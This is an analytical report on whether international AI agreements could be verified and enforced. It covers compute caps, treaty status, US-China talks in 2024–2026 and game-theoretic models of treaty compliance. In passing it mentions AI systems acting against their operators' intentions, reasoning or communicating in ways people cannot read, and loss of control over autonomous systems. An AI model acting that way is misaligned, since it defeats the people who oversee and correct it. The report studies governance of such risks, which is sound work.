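# Can international rules on AI be enforced on every state? Verification, China's state capacity and public opinion

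## What an international rule on AI would ask of states

An international rule on AI is an agreement between governments on which AI systems people may build or use on their territory, under what conditions, and how other governments can check compliance. Most current proposals concern frontier models, the most capable general AI systems of their time. Advocates fear that these systems could help people break into networks or make weapons, or could act against their operators' intentions. On 1 July 2026 a UN panel of 40 experts warned that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. The panel's co-chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, said in the United Nations (2026) announcement that science "currently cannot guarantee" that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm.

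Restraint by one country does little to reduce that danger if a rival carries on, so people soon ask whether every state that matters would obey a rule. As of December 2026, no international agreement limits the capability of the models that companies or governments may build.

### Making a frontier model

The process starts with chips that can carry out huge numbers of multiplications at once. A few firms design them, of which Nvidia is the best known. Very few factories, most of them in Taiwan, can make the best ones, and these factories depend on lithography machines from one Dutch company, ASML. A developer fills a data centre with tens or hundreds of thousands of these chips, plus the cooling, cabling and power supply they need.

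Training then builds the model, which is a very long list of numbers called parameters or weights. The weights start out random. The developer's software feeds in a stretch of text, compares the model's prediction of what comes next with the actual text, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over trillions of words. In a later stage, the model attempts tasks, such as writing working code, and the software reinforces whatever led to success. The result is a file of weights, and running it to answer a question or do a job is called inference. A single answer takes very little computing power compared with a training run, but serving millions of users, or running thousands of copies on one research problem, takes a great deal. Some developers publish their weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run these open-weight models, and no government can recall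 the copies.

Compute is the computing power used to build or run AI. How long a training run takes depends on how much compute it needs and how much the developer's chips supply. If the run needs C operations and the developer has N chips, each capable of r operations a second but achieving only a fraction u of that in practice, the run takes C / (N × r × u) seconds. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, performs at most about 10^15 operations a second. At 40% of that rate, 100,000 H100s would finish a run of 10^26 operations, a round figure used for illustration, in about 29 days, while 10,000 would need more than nine months. The larger cluster would draw well over 100 megawatts, enough for a small city.

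Figures like these are why so many proposals try to limit compute. Chips, buildings and power lines are physical and expensive, whereas an algorithm can be sent in an email. But compute is an imperfect measure of danger. As researchers find better methods, the same number of operations produces a more capable model, so a fixed cap would in effect loosen every year.

A rule could apply at any point along this chain. Governments could restrict the sale of chips and chipmaking machines (export controls already do this, though without the buyer's agreement). They could make owners register large data centres, cap the size of training runs, or bar developers from releasing a model or publishing its weights until someone has checked it. They could also restrict what systems do, whatever their size. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, suggests that leading states might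 agree to limit uncontrollably rapid AI research by AI agents, agents' ability to reason or communicate in ways people cannot read, and their use to attack designated critical infrastructure or support coups. Such limits address the danger more directly than a cap on training operations does, but compliance is harder to measure from outside.

### Four kinds of rule, from light to heavy

The least demanding rule requires states to share information about which companies train frontier models, where the large data centres are, and what has gone wrong. A state that agrees gives up some secrecy but no capability. Sharing is still risky, because a rival could use a list of data centres to choose targets and an honest accident report to find weak points.

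Safety testing would require more. Developers would have to examine a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it or training it further, and a public body or an outside auditor would check the results. Official proposals went roughly this far in autumn 2026. In September, leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. Two legal scholars, Martin and Kelly (2026), argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that outsiders could verify and audit constraints on both development and deployment. How much the rule demands of a state depends largely on what happens after a failed test. A rule with no consequences for failure would amount to information sharing with more administrative work. If the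 developer must stop, the state has accepted that its own companies may sometimes have to hold back a product, even though foreign competitors would welcome the delay.

Limits on training require states to give up capability directly. An agreement might cap the number of computing operations in a single training run, slow the rate at which that cap rises, or restrict a method, such as letting AI systems do most of the work of building their successors. Many advocates describe the aim as pacing, which means slowing the growth of capabilities, without stopping development, so that safety work can keep up. These limits also require a different kind of evidence. A government can show that a model passed its tests by presenting the model, but to show that it is complying with a training cap, it has to prove that nobody on its territory has run a larger training job than the agreement allows.

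A full halt would stop all training beyond some existing level, either for a fixed period or until the parties agree that it is safe to resume. To have much effect, it would also have to cover military and intelligence laboratories. In one respect it is easier to check than a cap, because any large training run would be a violation and inspectors would not need to measure its size. But data centres would still run finished models, so inspectors would have to tell training from inference. A full halt probably also creates the strongest temptation to cheat, since a state that secretly kept training could gain an advantage over those that had stopped.

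A more demanding rule requires states to see more of each other's affairs. *Treaty-Following AI* describes this as a trade-off between security and transparency, because the monitoring that would reassure the other parties may also expose secrets that a state has good reason to keep. The article proposes a partial solution, in which states deploy AI agents designed to refuse any instruction that would breach a designated treaty. If that worked, it would help with promises about how governments use AI. It would do much less for a cap on training, which concerns what developers build, and the proposal does not cover agents that private companies deploy.

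### From signature to obedience

Signing a treaty, ratifying it and being bound by it are separate steps, though people often confuse them. A government that signs a treaty signals that it intends to join, and in the meantime it must not act in ways that would defeat the treaty's purpose. It consents to be bound when it ratifies, usually after some domestic procedure. In the United States, two-thirds of the senators voting must support the treaty, and in China the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides on important treaties. Even after a state ratifies, the obligations may not apply yet, because most multilateral treaties enter into force only once a set number of states have ratified.

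Compliance means that a state's conduct matches what it agreed to. A state can comply because it fears punishment, because it thinks the rule wise, or because the rule forbids nothing it wanted to do, so a high rate of compliance with an undemanding treaty is weak evidence that states would comply with a demanding one. Verification means collecting and checking evidence about whether states comply. Enforcement is what other states do to prevent, punish or reverse a violation. Any of the three can occur without the others. For example, inspectors may catch a violation that nobody is willing to punish, and a state may comply for decades without inspections.

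States would have to control private companies, which build most frontier AI models. Nuclear weapons mostly don't raise this problem, because governments build the warheads. A government that ratified a limit on AI training in good faith would still have to pass a law, find out what its companies were doing and stop any training that broke the limit.

### Two senses of "universal"

A demand that "every country" obey can mean universal membership, in which every state joins, or universal coverage, in which every state capable of the dangerous activity obeys, whether or not the rest have signed.

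An agreement's membership and its coverage of frontier AI can differ greatly, because so few states could train a frontier model today. Advanced chips, computing infrastructure and AI capabilities remain concentrated mainly in the United States and China, according to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026). An agreement among 190 states that left out either country would have nearly universal membership but miss much of the world's capacity to train frontier models, while a deal between only those two would cover most of it.

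Coverage is harder to determine than membership, however, because the list of capable states depends on the rule and the date. For a cap on very large training runs, the list includes countries that host big data centres as well as those whose companies own them, because a firm facing a cap at home could otherwise rent or build data centres abroad. For a rule on the misuse of open-weight models, the list includes almost every state. The list also grows as chips spread and training methods improve, so a treaty that covers every capable state in its first year could have gaps five years later even if no state has broken it.

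### What existed in late 2026

The nearest thing to a binding global text is the framework convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature in Vilnius. The Council, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, let some non-member states help draft the convention and sign it. Albania's signature in June 2026 brought the total to 21, according to the Council of Europe (2026). The United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Canada and the EU have signed, but China and Russia have not.

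The convention also shows that states can sign a treaty without being bound by it. To enter into force, it needs five ratifications, at least three of them from the Council's member states. In late October 2026, the page *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* in the Dutch government's treaty database listed only one, by the EU, which is not a member state, so the treaty is not in force. A non-member that took no part in the drafting, such as China, can join only if the Council invites it. The Council can do so only after the convention enters into force and with the consent of every party.

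Even once in force, the Council of Europe convention would do little about frontier development. It excludes national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests. It also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A company could therefore train the most capable model in the world, and a defence ministry could use it, without the convention applying to either. Monitoring is mostly self-reporting. Each party reports to a conference of the parties within two years of joining and periodically afterwards, and appoints its own independent oversight body. The conference can make recommendations and help to settle disputes amicably, but it has no inspectors, and the convention sets no penalty for a breach.

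Summit declarations reach more of the states that matter and bind none of them. The series began at Bletchley Park in England in 2023, where the United States and China both endorsed a statement on the risks of frontier AI, and continued in Seoul and then in Paris, where the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign. At the fourth summit, in India in February 2026, 86 countries put their names to a call for "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI, Washington and Beijing among them. Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026) noted that the text contained no concrete commitment to regulate and pointed instead to voluntary initiatives. That breadth of support is real, but it probably owes a good deal to how little the signatories promised. (Direct talks between the United States and China run on a separate track.)

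China has meanwhile founded its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai in July 2026, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia took part. The organisation's stated aims are international cooperation and the "healthy, orderly development" of AI, and the ministry mentions no limit on training in its account.

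The United Nations comes closest to universal membership. In August 2025 the General Assembly resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created a scientific panel and an annual meeting, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity and write a yearly report that must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so they may describe a danger but not tell governments what to do about it. The dialogue is a platform for discussion and lasts up to two days a year. Both bodies are restricted to non-military AI. The Council of Europe convention has much the same gap, which is a problem because a military laboratory is an obvious place to continue work that a civilian rule had stopped.

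Delegations from 163 countries attended the first dialogue, in Geneva in July 2026, according to the United Nations' page *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports that the co-chairs saw governments converging on four points: AI's promise for development, the divide between countries that have computing power and skills and those that lack them, the protection of human rights and of children, and the need for cooperation. The four points did not include limits on developing AI. The United States has objected even to this arrangement. According to the Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper, an American official said Washington would not "cede authority over AI to international bodies" open to influence by authoritarian regimes.

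The second dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its co-chairs, who have a slightly stronger mandate than their predecessors, are to consult governments and seek "common understandings" on priorities for international AI governance. These understandings will feed into a wider UN review of digital cooperation, at which the General Assembly may also decide whether to continue the panel and the dialogue.

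## What China and the United States have agreed and refused

The United States and China have held most of their talks with each other about AI outside the UN, and have agreed on little. Their officials met for one day in 2024. Xi Jinping has promised two American presidents that humans will stay in charge of certain military decisions, although the evidence for the second promise comes from American accounts. In 2026 the two governments also agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. Neither has accepted any limit on what its companies may build.

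### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Joe Biden and Xi agreed in California in November 2023 that their governments should talk about AI, and delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans wanted to discuss the risks of advanced systems and complained about China's misuse of AI. The Chinese delegation objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry and argued that the UN should be the main forum. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round.

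The talks probably failed because American officials had said beforehand that they would not negotiate over their technology restrictions. China cared most about those restrictions, so its diplomats had little reason to discuss the subjects Washington preferred. Donald Trump's election that November then led to the replacement of the administration that had arranged the talks. The newsletter aisafetychina, in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, describes a two-year freeze after Geneva but credits the meeting with one result.

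That result came in Lima on 16 November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise required little of either country. The United States had already adopted this as policy in 2022, and China had given no public sign of wanting a machine to make the decision. The promise also covers only the decision to use the weapons, so an AI system that wrongly reported incoming missiles could start a war even if a human kept formal control.

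Sun Chenghao, a security scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, wants to build on the Lima statement by bringing in Britain, France and Russia and by agreeing detailed red lines for AI in nuclear command systems. Sun considers a total ban on AI in those systems unrealistic.

### Beijing, May 2026

The freeze ended when Trump visited Beijing on 13–15 May 2026. China's Foreign Ministry announced that the presidents had agreed to establish an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, but did not give its scope. According to aisafetychina, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted the talks to stop powerful models from spreading to "non-state actors", such as terrorists and criminals. This is an easier aim than mutual restraint, because neither government has to concede anything to the other. Before the summit, Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, had suggested a wider agenda, calling for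 a "race to the top" on safety.

Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks, but Beijing did not confirm that timetable. In September, just before Xi's return visit, the two countries' trade negotiators also discussed AI, as China Daily reported in *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Trade teams, rather than specialists in AI safety or arms control, therefore prepared the next agreement.

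### Two versions of the September agreement

Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September. On the morning of the main talks, Trump said that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026).

The White House published the outcome late the following night. The two countries would create a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on "risks and benefits related to SI", to meet next by November, and open a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. China's Foreign Ministry issued its own one-page statement, which listed a communication mechanism for AI-related incidents, discussion of risks and benefits, and an AI dialogue in November, as the Associated Press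 reported in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

So the two governments described the same deal, which is more than they managed after Geneva. The differences are in the framing.

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, and the White House said both countries had agreed to use it. Chinese official reports kept the ordinary Chinese term for artificial intelligence. The difference is probably harmless, but researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far beyond human ability, and under that definition a channel for "SI incidents" would cover nothing that has happened so far. Anyone drafting a binding text would have to settle which meaning applies.

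Chinese Foreign Minister Wang Yi also told reporters that the presidents had agreed to use the dialogue to prevent the misuse of AI, in a briefing that Liu (2026) published as *开辟大国相处正确之道 书写中美关系历史新篇*. According to the official report in Yicai's *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026), Xi told Trump that humans must keep control of AI, and that the two countries should each play to their strengths instead of guarding against each other. The last remark seems to be a complaint about American chip restrictions, though Xi did not name them.

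Neither government explained how the incident channel would work. Berkowitz pointed out that nobody had defined which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other. Xiao Qian, a colleague of Sun's at Tsinghua, warns that one country could mistake another's malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. A quick message might prevent that, but the sender would have to admit that its developers had lost control of a system, perhaps before it knew how or why. Without an agreed threshold, each government can decide that its own accidents are not serious enough to report.

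Eastmoney's *中美人工智能対話机制更多体现美方思路？* (2026) reports that a foreign journalist suggested to the Chinese Foreign Ministry at a press conference on 28 September that the mechanism seemed to follow American thinking. The journalist noted that China had favoured broad multilateral rules, while Washington wanted a narrow arrangement on safety and warnings. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, did not dispute the comparison. He restated China's view that the UN should play the central role and said that China was also willing to keep talking to the United States, Xinhua reported in *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026).

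### What November produced

Bessent described the planned exchange in a speech in New York on 10 November. The two sides would share methods for testing advanced models and set up a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The dialogue did not commit either side to slowing AI development, as ChinaTechNews noted in *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

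The talks were still due on 17 November, and neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days later and discussed AI. It is unclear whether officials also held a separate session of the dialogue. The three public accounts of the presidents' conversation don't match.

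Trump told NBC that the two leaders favoured "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what that meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day, Bessent reported an agreement that humans must take part in military decisions that use AI. The official Chinese report, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (ed. Xiong, 2026), does not mention this agreement. In it, Xi asks for closer coordination against AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control.

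If Bessent's account is right, the Shenzhen promise extends the Lima one well beyond nuclear weapons, but how far is uncertain. In a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" made by AI. Later in the same interview, he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A drone that picks its own target would break the first, broader version but could comply with the second. Xi's general words about human control are compatible with either, so for now it is best to treat the military agreement as an American description of a conversation.

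The presidents expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

### How China answered the calls for a slowdown

Shortly before the Washington summit, Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, called for frontier AI development to slow down, and several rival executives agreed. Both presidents rejected such calls, according to Al Jazeera's report *Trump hails 'very productive' talks with China's Xi* (2026).

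Xi refused by talking about something else. In the official reports, neither his remarks to Trump nor Wang's comments on AI mention the pace of AI development. Wang said that China and the United States had the ability and the responsibility both to develop AI well and to control it well. China seems to think that AI can be kept under control without being slowed, which advocates of pacing dispute.

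This reflects a suspicion that limits proposed by Americans would serve American interests. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai expressed it carefully in May, some months before the calls for a slowdown. According to aisafetychina, Cai wrote that China would not accept "being folded passively" into compliance frameworks that the United States had defined alone, and that AI security should not become an "all-purpose justification" for treating civilian AI, open-source models or scientific exchange as security threats.

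American conduct gives the suspicion some support. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese firms rent. After the meeting, Bessent said the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead. A Chinese official who saw both in one week could reasonably conclude that Washington wants to stay ahead of China.

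Whether a limit would lock in the current ranking depends on its design. If an agreement froze each country's models where they stood, China would stay behind. A common cap set above both countries' current level would stop the American companies first and give the Chinese ones time to catch up. American opponents of a slowdown worry about China catching up this way, so a proposal that doesn't specify the level can look like a trap in both capitals.

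Chinese scholars have named conditions under which they would favour cooperation. Cai's are the fullest:

- Reciprocity. Both countries would exchange incident reports, methods for evaluating models and results from red-teaming, which means attacking a system deliberately to find its weaknesses.
- A bounded scope, confined to high-risk matters such as cyberattacks, loss of control over autonomous systems and AI in nuclear command.
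- Openness to developing countries, so that a few technological powers do not write the rules alone.

Xiao is more modest, calling a sweeping framework between the two countries "unrealistic" and recommending narrow projects such as joint exercises and agreed terminology. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a Beijing think tank, argued that only China and the United States have the capacity to bring other countries into an effective system. That view is hard to reconcile with Cai's wish for openness, and Chinese diplomacy has not reconciled them.

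These writers do not speak for the government, but the reciprocity that Cai asks for also appears in official language. In September the presidents agreed to base relations on "respect, fairness and reciprocity". According to Liu's report of the briefing, Wang defined fairness partly as not pursuing one-sided absolute advantage. By that definition, an agreement that locked in an American lead would be unfair, however much it improved safety.

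### China's own proposals

In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, China called for AI to remain under human control and opposed exclusive groups and the use of technological monopolies to disrupt supply chains. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang presented China's Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai and proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which was founded a year later without the United States.

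Much of the 2025 plan concerns development: computing infrastructure, shared data, industrial uses, and help for countries that have little of these. On safety, China proposed risk assessments, a system for testing and evaluating AI, management tiered by risk, and ways to share information about threats and respond to emergencies. These ideas overlap with what Bessent said the two governments would discuss. China did not propose international inspectors or a cap on training.

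The plan's reliance on the UN also suits Beijing. Most UN members are developing countries that want access to AI more than they want limits on it, and a forum that works by broad agreement is unlikely to impose anything on a major power. Chinese support for global governance is therefore weak evidence of Chinese support for restraint. The proposals may still be sincere, since a government that worried about AI accidents and also wanted to catch up would write much the same plan.

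### What the United States has refused

American officials have been much blunter. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. That July, three days before China released its plan, the White House published its own plan to achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged" technological dominance and counter Chinese influence in international bodies. In September 2025, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over AI. American officials objected to the UN's Geneva dialogue on the same grounds in July 2026.

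Trump has extended the refusal to dealings with China. In late September 2026 he said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI, because it would hurt American companies, KSL reported in *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*. At the Washington summit he agreed to the alert system but was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In Shenzhen on 19 November he again opposed global rules that could constrain AI, EconoTimes reported in *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). He also endorsed minimum guardrails that day.

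The contradiction shrinks when the reasons American officials give are considered separately. Their fear that authoritarian governments would gain influence over American policy is an argument against large international bodies, but it largely doesn't apply to a treaty between two countries. Their fear of stifling an industry is an argument against heavy rules but not light ones, which may be all that "minimum guardrails" means. The wish to stay ahead of China is the serious obstacle, since a limit that bound both countries equally would restrain the leader too. Bessent, the official most closely involved in the talks, presents cooperation as compatible with keeping the lead. That position works for an alert channel but would be very hard to maintain for a cap on training.

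American policy has shifted, though. Trump wanted no change in September but wanted some minimum in November. The refusals describe what Washington will accept now, but they are probably a poor guide to what it would accept after a serious accident or under another president, because its positions are not firm and depend so much on one person.

Xi's public position is more favourable to safeguards and has stayed the same through more meetings. He has not had to give anything up for it so far, because no American government has offered him a limit to accept or reject.

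### The record by kind of rule

China and the United States have a deal on only one of the four kinds of rule, information sharing. They have agreed to a dialogue and an incident channel, but have published no definition of an incident, no deadline for reporting one and no duty to report. No published outcome includes a list of frontier developers or large data centres, which even a light agreement might require.

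The two governments plan to compare methods of safety testing, but neither has promised the other that its companies will test a model before release or that a failed test will have consequences. A mutual promise to test is an obvious candidate for a minimum guardrail, since Bessent has raised testing with China and China's 2025 plan includes it. Each country could run its own tests, which would postpone the harder question of whether China would admit foreign inspectors.

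China and the United States have made no agreement on training limits or a full halt. Xi's phrase about keeping AI under human control could in principle justify a ban on systems that nobody knows how to control, but neither government has tied it to any measurable property.

The promises about weapons fall outside the four kinds because they restrict how armed forces use AI, but not what developers build. They cover military affairs, which the UN's panel and dialogue are not allowed to do. However, the two governments have announced no way to check that the promises are kept, and neither military can easily tell from outside whether a human or a program made a decision in the other's command centre.

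## Why a state would sign, and why it might cheat

China and the United States could promise to keep humans in charge of some military decisions without any way of checking, because keeping the promise requires little sacrifice. A limit on AI training would require a large sacrifice from both, so each would need a reason to believe that the other would comply. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, models this problem in two very different ways. People who disagree about whether an AI treaty could work often have different models in mind.

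### Two games

Two states, A and B, each decide whether to hold back on frontier AI or to race, and neither sees the other's choice in advance. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. In a prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs look like this:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by doing the same and 5 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. Racing is better for A in both cases, and B reasons the same way, so both end up with 1 when they could have had 3. Signing a treaty doesn't help by itself, because it doesn't change the payoffs.

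In an assurance game (also called a stag hunt or trust dilemma), cheating on a partner who holds back no longer pays:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A still does better to race if B races. But if B holds back, A gets 10 by holding back too and only 2 by racing, so it holds back. Mutual racing and mutual restraint are both stable, so two states that would each rather stop can end up racing out of mistrust alone. This report takes the numbers from *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) but swaps the two outcomes in which only one state races. As printed, the numbers imply that a state would do better to hold back even against a rival that raced, which contradicts the paper's own description of the game.

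If A thinks B will hold back with probability q, holding back is worth 10q to A and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), so A holds back when q is above 1/9, or about 11%. This is why Katzke and Futerman think that verification could be far from perfect and still support an agreement. But the threshold depends heavily on the payoffs. If being the only one to stop were worth −20 instead of 0, A would need to be 72% sure that B would hold back. Katzke and Futerman assume that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, which makes −20 seem more realistic than 0. They could reply that a mutual race would be nearly as bad, since they expect it to risk war and loss of control. If a mutual race were worth −15 rather than 1, the threshold would fall to 38%.

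### What governments believe about the danger

The game two states are playing depends largely on how dangerous they think AI is. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, shows this with a simple model. Suppose winning the race safely is worth W, a catastrophe causes a loss of D, and a system built in the race causes a catastrophe with probability d. A state whose rival has stopped can stop too and get 0, or build alone and get (1 − d)W − dD on average. It prefers to stop when d is greater than W/(W + D).

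If a catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 50%. It falls to 10% if the catastrophe is nine times as bad, and to 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The states are in an assurance game above the threshold and a prisoner's dilemma below it. How bad losing the race would be doesn't affect the threshold, because a rival that has really stopped can't win. It does affect how sure a state must be that its rival has stopped, as in the −20 example.

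One reader of the essay objected that the benefit of winning might be as great as the harm from a catastrophe. For example, a leader who expected superintelligence to stop ageing could have a strong personal reason to take the risk.

The two governments may also disagree about the danger. Suppose both think a catastrophe would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, but Washington puts the probability of catastrophe at 20% and Beijing at 2%. Washington would stop if Beijing did, but Beijing would race regardless, so Washington would race too. One unworried government is enough to ruin the deal, even if it is wrong about the risk. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a paper from the American policy institute RAND, instead assumes that both countries perceive the same risks. It concludes that incentives will favour acceleration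 until the countries coordinate based on common knowledge of those risks. Its model assumes that exactly one country will develop artificial general intelligence (AI that can replace human thinking in most work), so it covers how carefully countries proceed but not whether they would be better off stopping.

A gap in capability matters too. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model a leader and a laggard that can each race, with a 15% chance of catastrophe if the racer wins, or pause for safety and progress more slowly. For evenly matched rivals in a winner-takes-all contest with little technical uncertainty, their formulas give roughly these results:

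- Both race if they think a catastrophe less than 1.6 times as bad as winning is good.
- Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, they are in an assurance game.
- Above 8.9 times, each pauses even if the other races.

Now suppose the leader has a 95% chance of winning when both sides make the same choice. The leader can reasonably pause whatever the laggard does. The laggard can raise its chance of winning from about 5% to 19% by racing against a leader that has paused, and it will race unless it thinks a catastrophe would be at least 3.9 times as bad as winning would be good. China is behind, so if both countries feared a catastrophe equally, China would have more reason to cheat than the United States. American officials who distrust a mutual pause therefore have some reason to, even if they are wrong about Chinese intentions.

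Roussel and colleagues think that governments are becoming more worried, which would favour a pause. Much of their evidence on governments dates from 2023 and 2024, including Biden's executive order on AI safety, which Trump revoked in January 2025, so the trend is less steady than they suggest. (Two of the seven authors also work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.)

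A more radical objection is that fear makes no difference at all. In a nuclear standoff, the more destructive a war would be, the more a state would need to gain before it struck first. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that this restraint disappears in an AI race, because a state that waits does nothing to reduce the risk if its rival goes ahead anyway. The harm from a disaster then counts equally against waiting and going ahead, so it cancels out. This is right about a race without an agreement, and it matches the right-hand column of the assurance game. But if a state can make its rival's restraint depend on its own, waiting does reduce the risk, and the harm counts again. The disagreement is therefore about whether a treaty could create that link.

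Trump is set on keeping the American lead in AI, and Xi has said nothing about slowing down. Both governments currently act as though a limit on AI training would be a prisoner's dilemma.

### How likely detection has to be

In a prisoner's dilemma, a treaty has to make cheating unprofitable. Let G be what a state gains from cheating that nobody detects, L what it loses if others catch it, and p the probability that they catch it in time. Compared with compliance, cheating is worth (1 − p)G − pL on average. It fails to pay when

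p > G / (G + L).

If a state gains 100 from cheating undetected (G) and loses 50 if caught (L), the probability of catching it must exceed 67% to deter it. If L rises to 300, the probability only has to exceed 25%. Heavy penalties can therefore make up for weak inspection if the state expects others to impose them. In an assurance game, G is negative as long as the other side complies, so the treaty needs no penalty and only has to reassure each side that the other will comply.

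Even a weaker fear of AI lowers G, the expected gain from cheating. Suppose a secret programme would bring a gain of 100 if it went well but had a 10% chance of a disaster that would set the state back 500. The expected gain falls to 40, and even the mild penalty of 50 now deters cheating at a detection probability of 44%.

A state's temptation to cheat depends on how much it wants to dominate. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that winning is probably worth at most 1.5 times what a state would have under cooperation, and puts the chance of catastrophe without coordination at 10%. If losing is worth nothing, a state would gain by cheating only if its chance of winning were above 1/(0.9 × 1.5), or 74%, which is roughly the 3-to-1 odds that the paper gives. Few governments could be that confident. But if winning were worth three times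 as much as cooperation, a 37% chance would be enough, and the paper accepts that winning could be worth two to ten times as much to states that valued every extra bit of territory and resources equally. The 3-to-1 threshold therefore applies only to states that are fairly content with what they have.

The chance of catching a covert AI programme in time depends heavily on how long the programme needs to achieve its aim. If inspectors have a 30% chance of finding it in any given year, they have about a 66% chance of finding it within three years (1 − 0.7³), just short of the 67% needed with the mild penalty. If the programme achieves its aim after one year, their chance is only 30%. A large training run may take only a month, which would give the same inspectors about a 3% chance. Building a secret data centre takes much longer and gives them more opportunities to find it, although a state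 might avoid building one by misusing chips it had already declared.

Even the 66% is probably too optimistic, because it depends on each year's inspections being independent of earlier ones. Inspectors who have missed a well-hidden site once are likely to miss it again.

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) shows that in conventional arms control, too, a state needs closer monitoring the faster it could arm and the more the new weapons would change the balance of power. A cap of a hundred nuclear weapons therefore needs less monitoring than a total ban, since a few extra bombs matter less to a state that already has many. An AI cap that left both countries with strong models might also need less monitoring than a ban, but only if a small breach brought only a small lead. That is doubtful if the extra capability speeds up the next round of AI research.

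### Why states keep most treaties

Governments don't usually make calculations like these every time a treaty obligation comes up. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, argue that it is more useful to assume that states tend to comply. They admit that nobody can prove this statistically. It is unclear, for instance, how to weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. But they expect compliance partly because states choose which treaties to join and negotiate terms that suit them. Afterwards, following the rule becomes bureaucratic routine, and an official who wants to break it openly has to persuade colleagues who would rather not reopen the question.

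When states do fail to comply with a treaty, Chayes and Chayes mostly blame unclear rules, governments' limited capacity, and social or economic changes beyond their control. They therefore favour better ways to settle disputes, technical and financial help, and more openness. They see punishment as costly, hard to organise and often unable to address the cause. They also think a treaty can succeed without strict compliance, as long as violations stay at a level the parties find acceptable.

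Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that compliance is generally high but think it shows much less than it seems to. They imagine a school board member who finds that the orchestras in her district make few mistakes despite a 75% cut in rehearsals. She decides that rehearsals are useless, not noticing that the orchestras have switched to easier music. States, similarly, choose treaties that they can keep without much effort. A treaty is therefore better judged by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done anyway, which Downs and colleagues call its depth.

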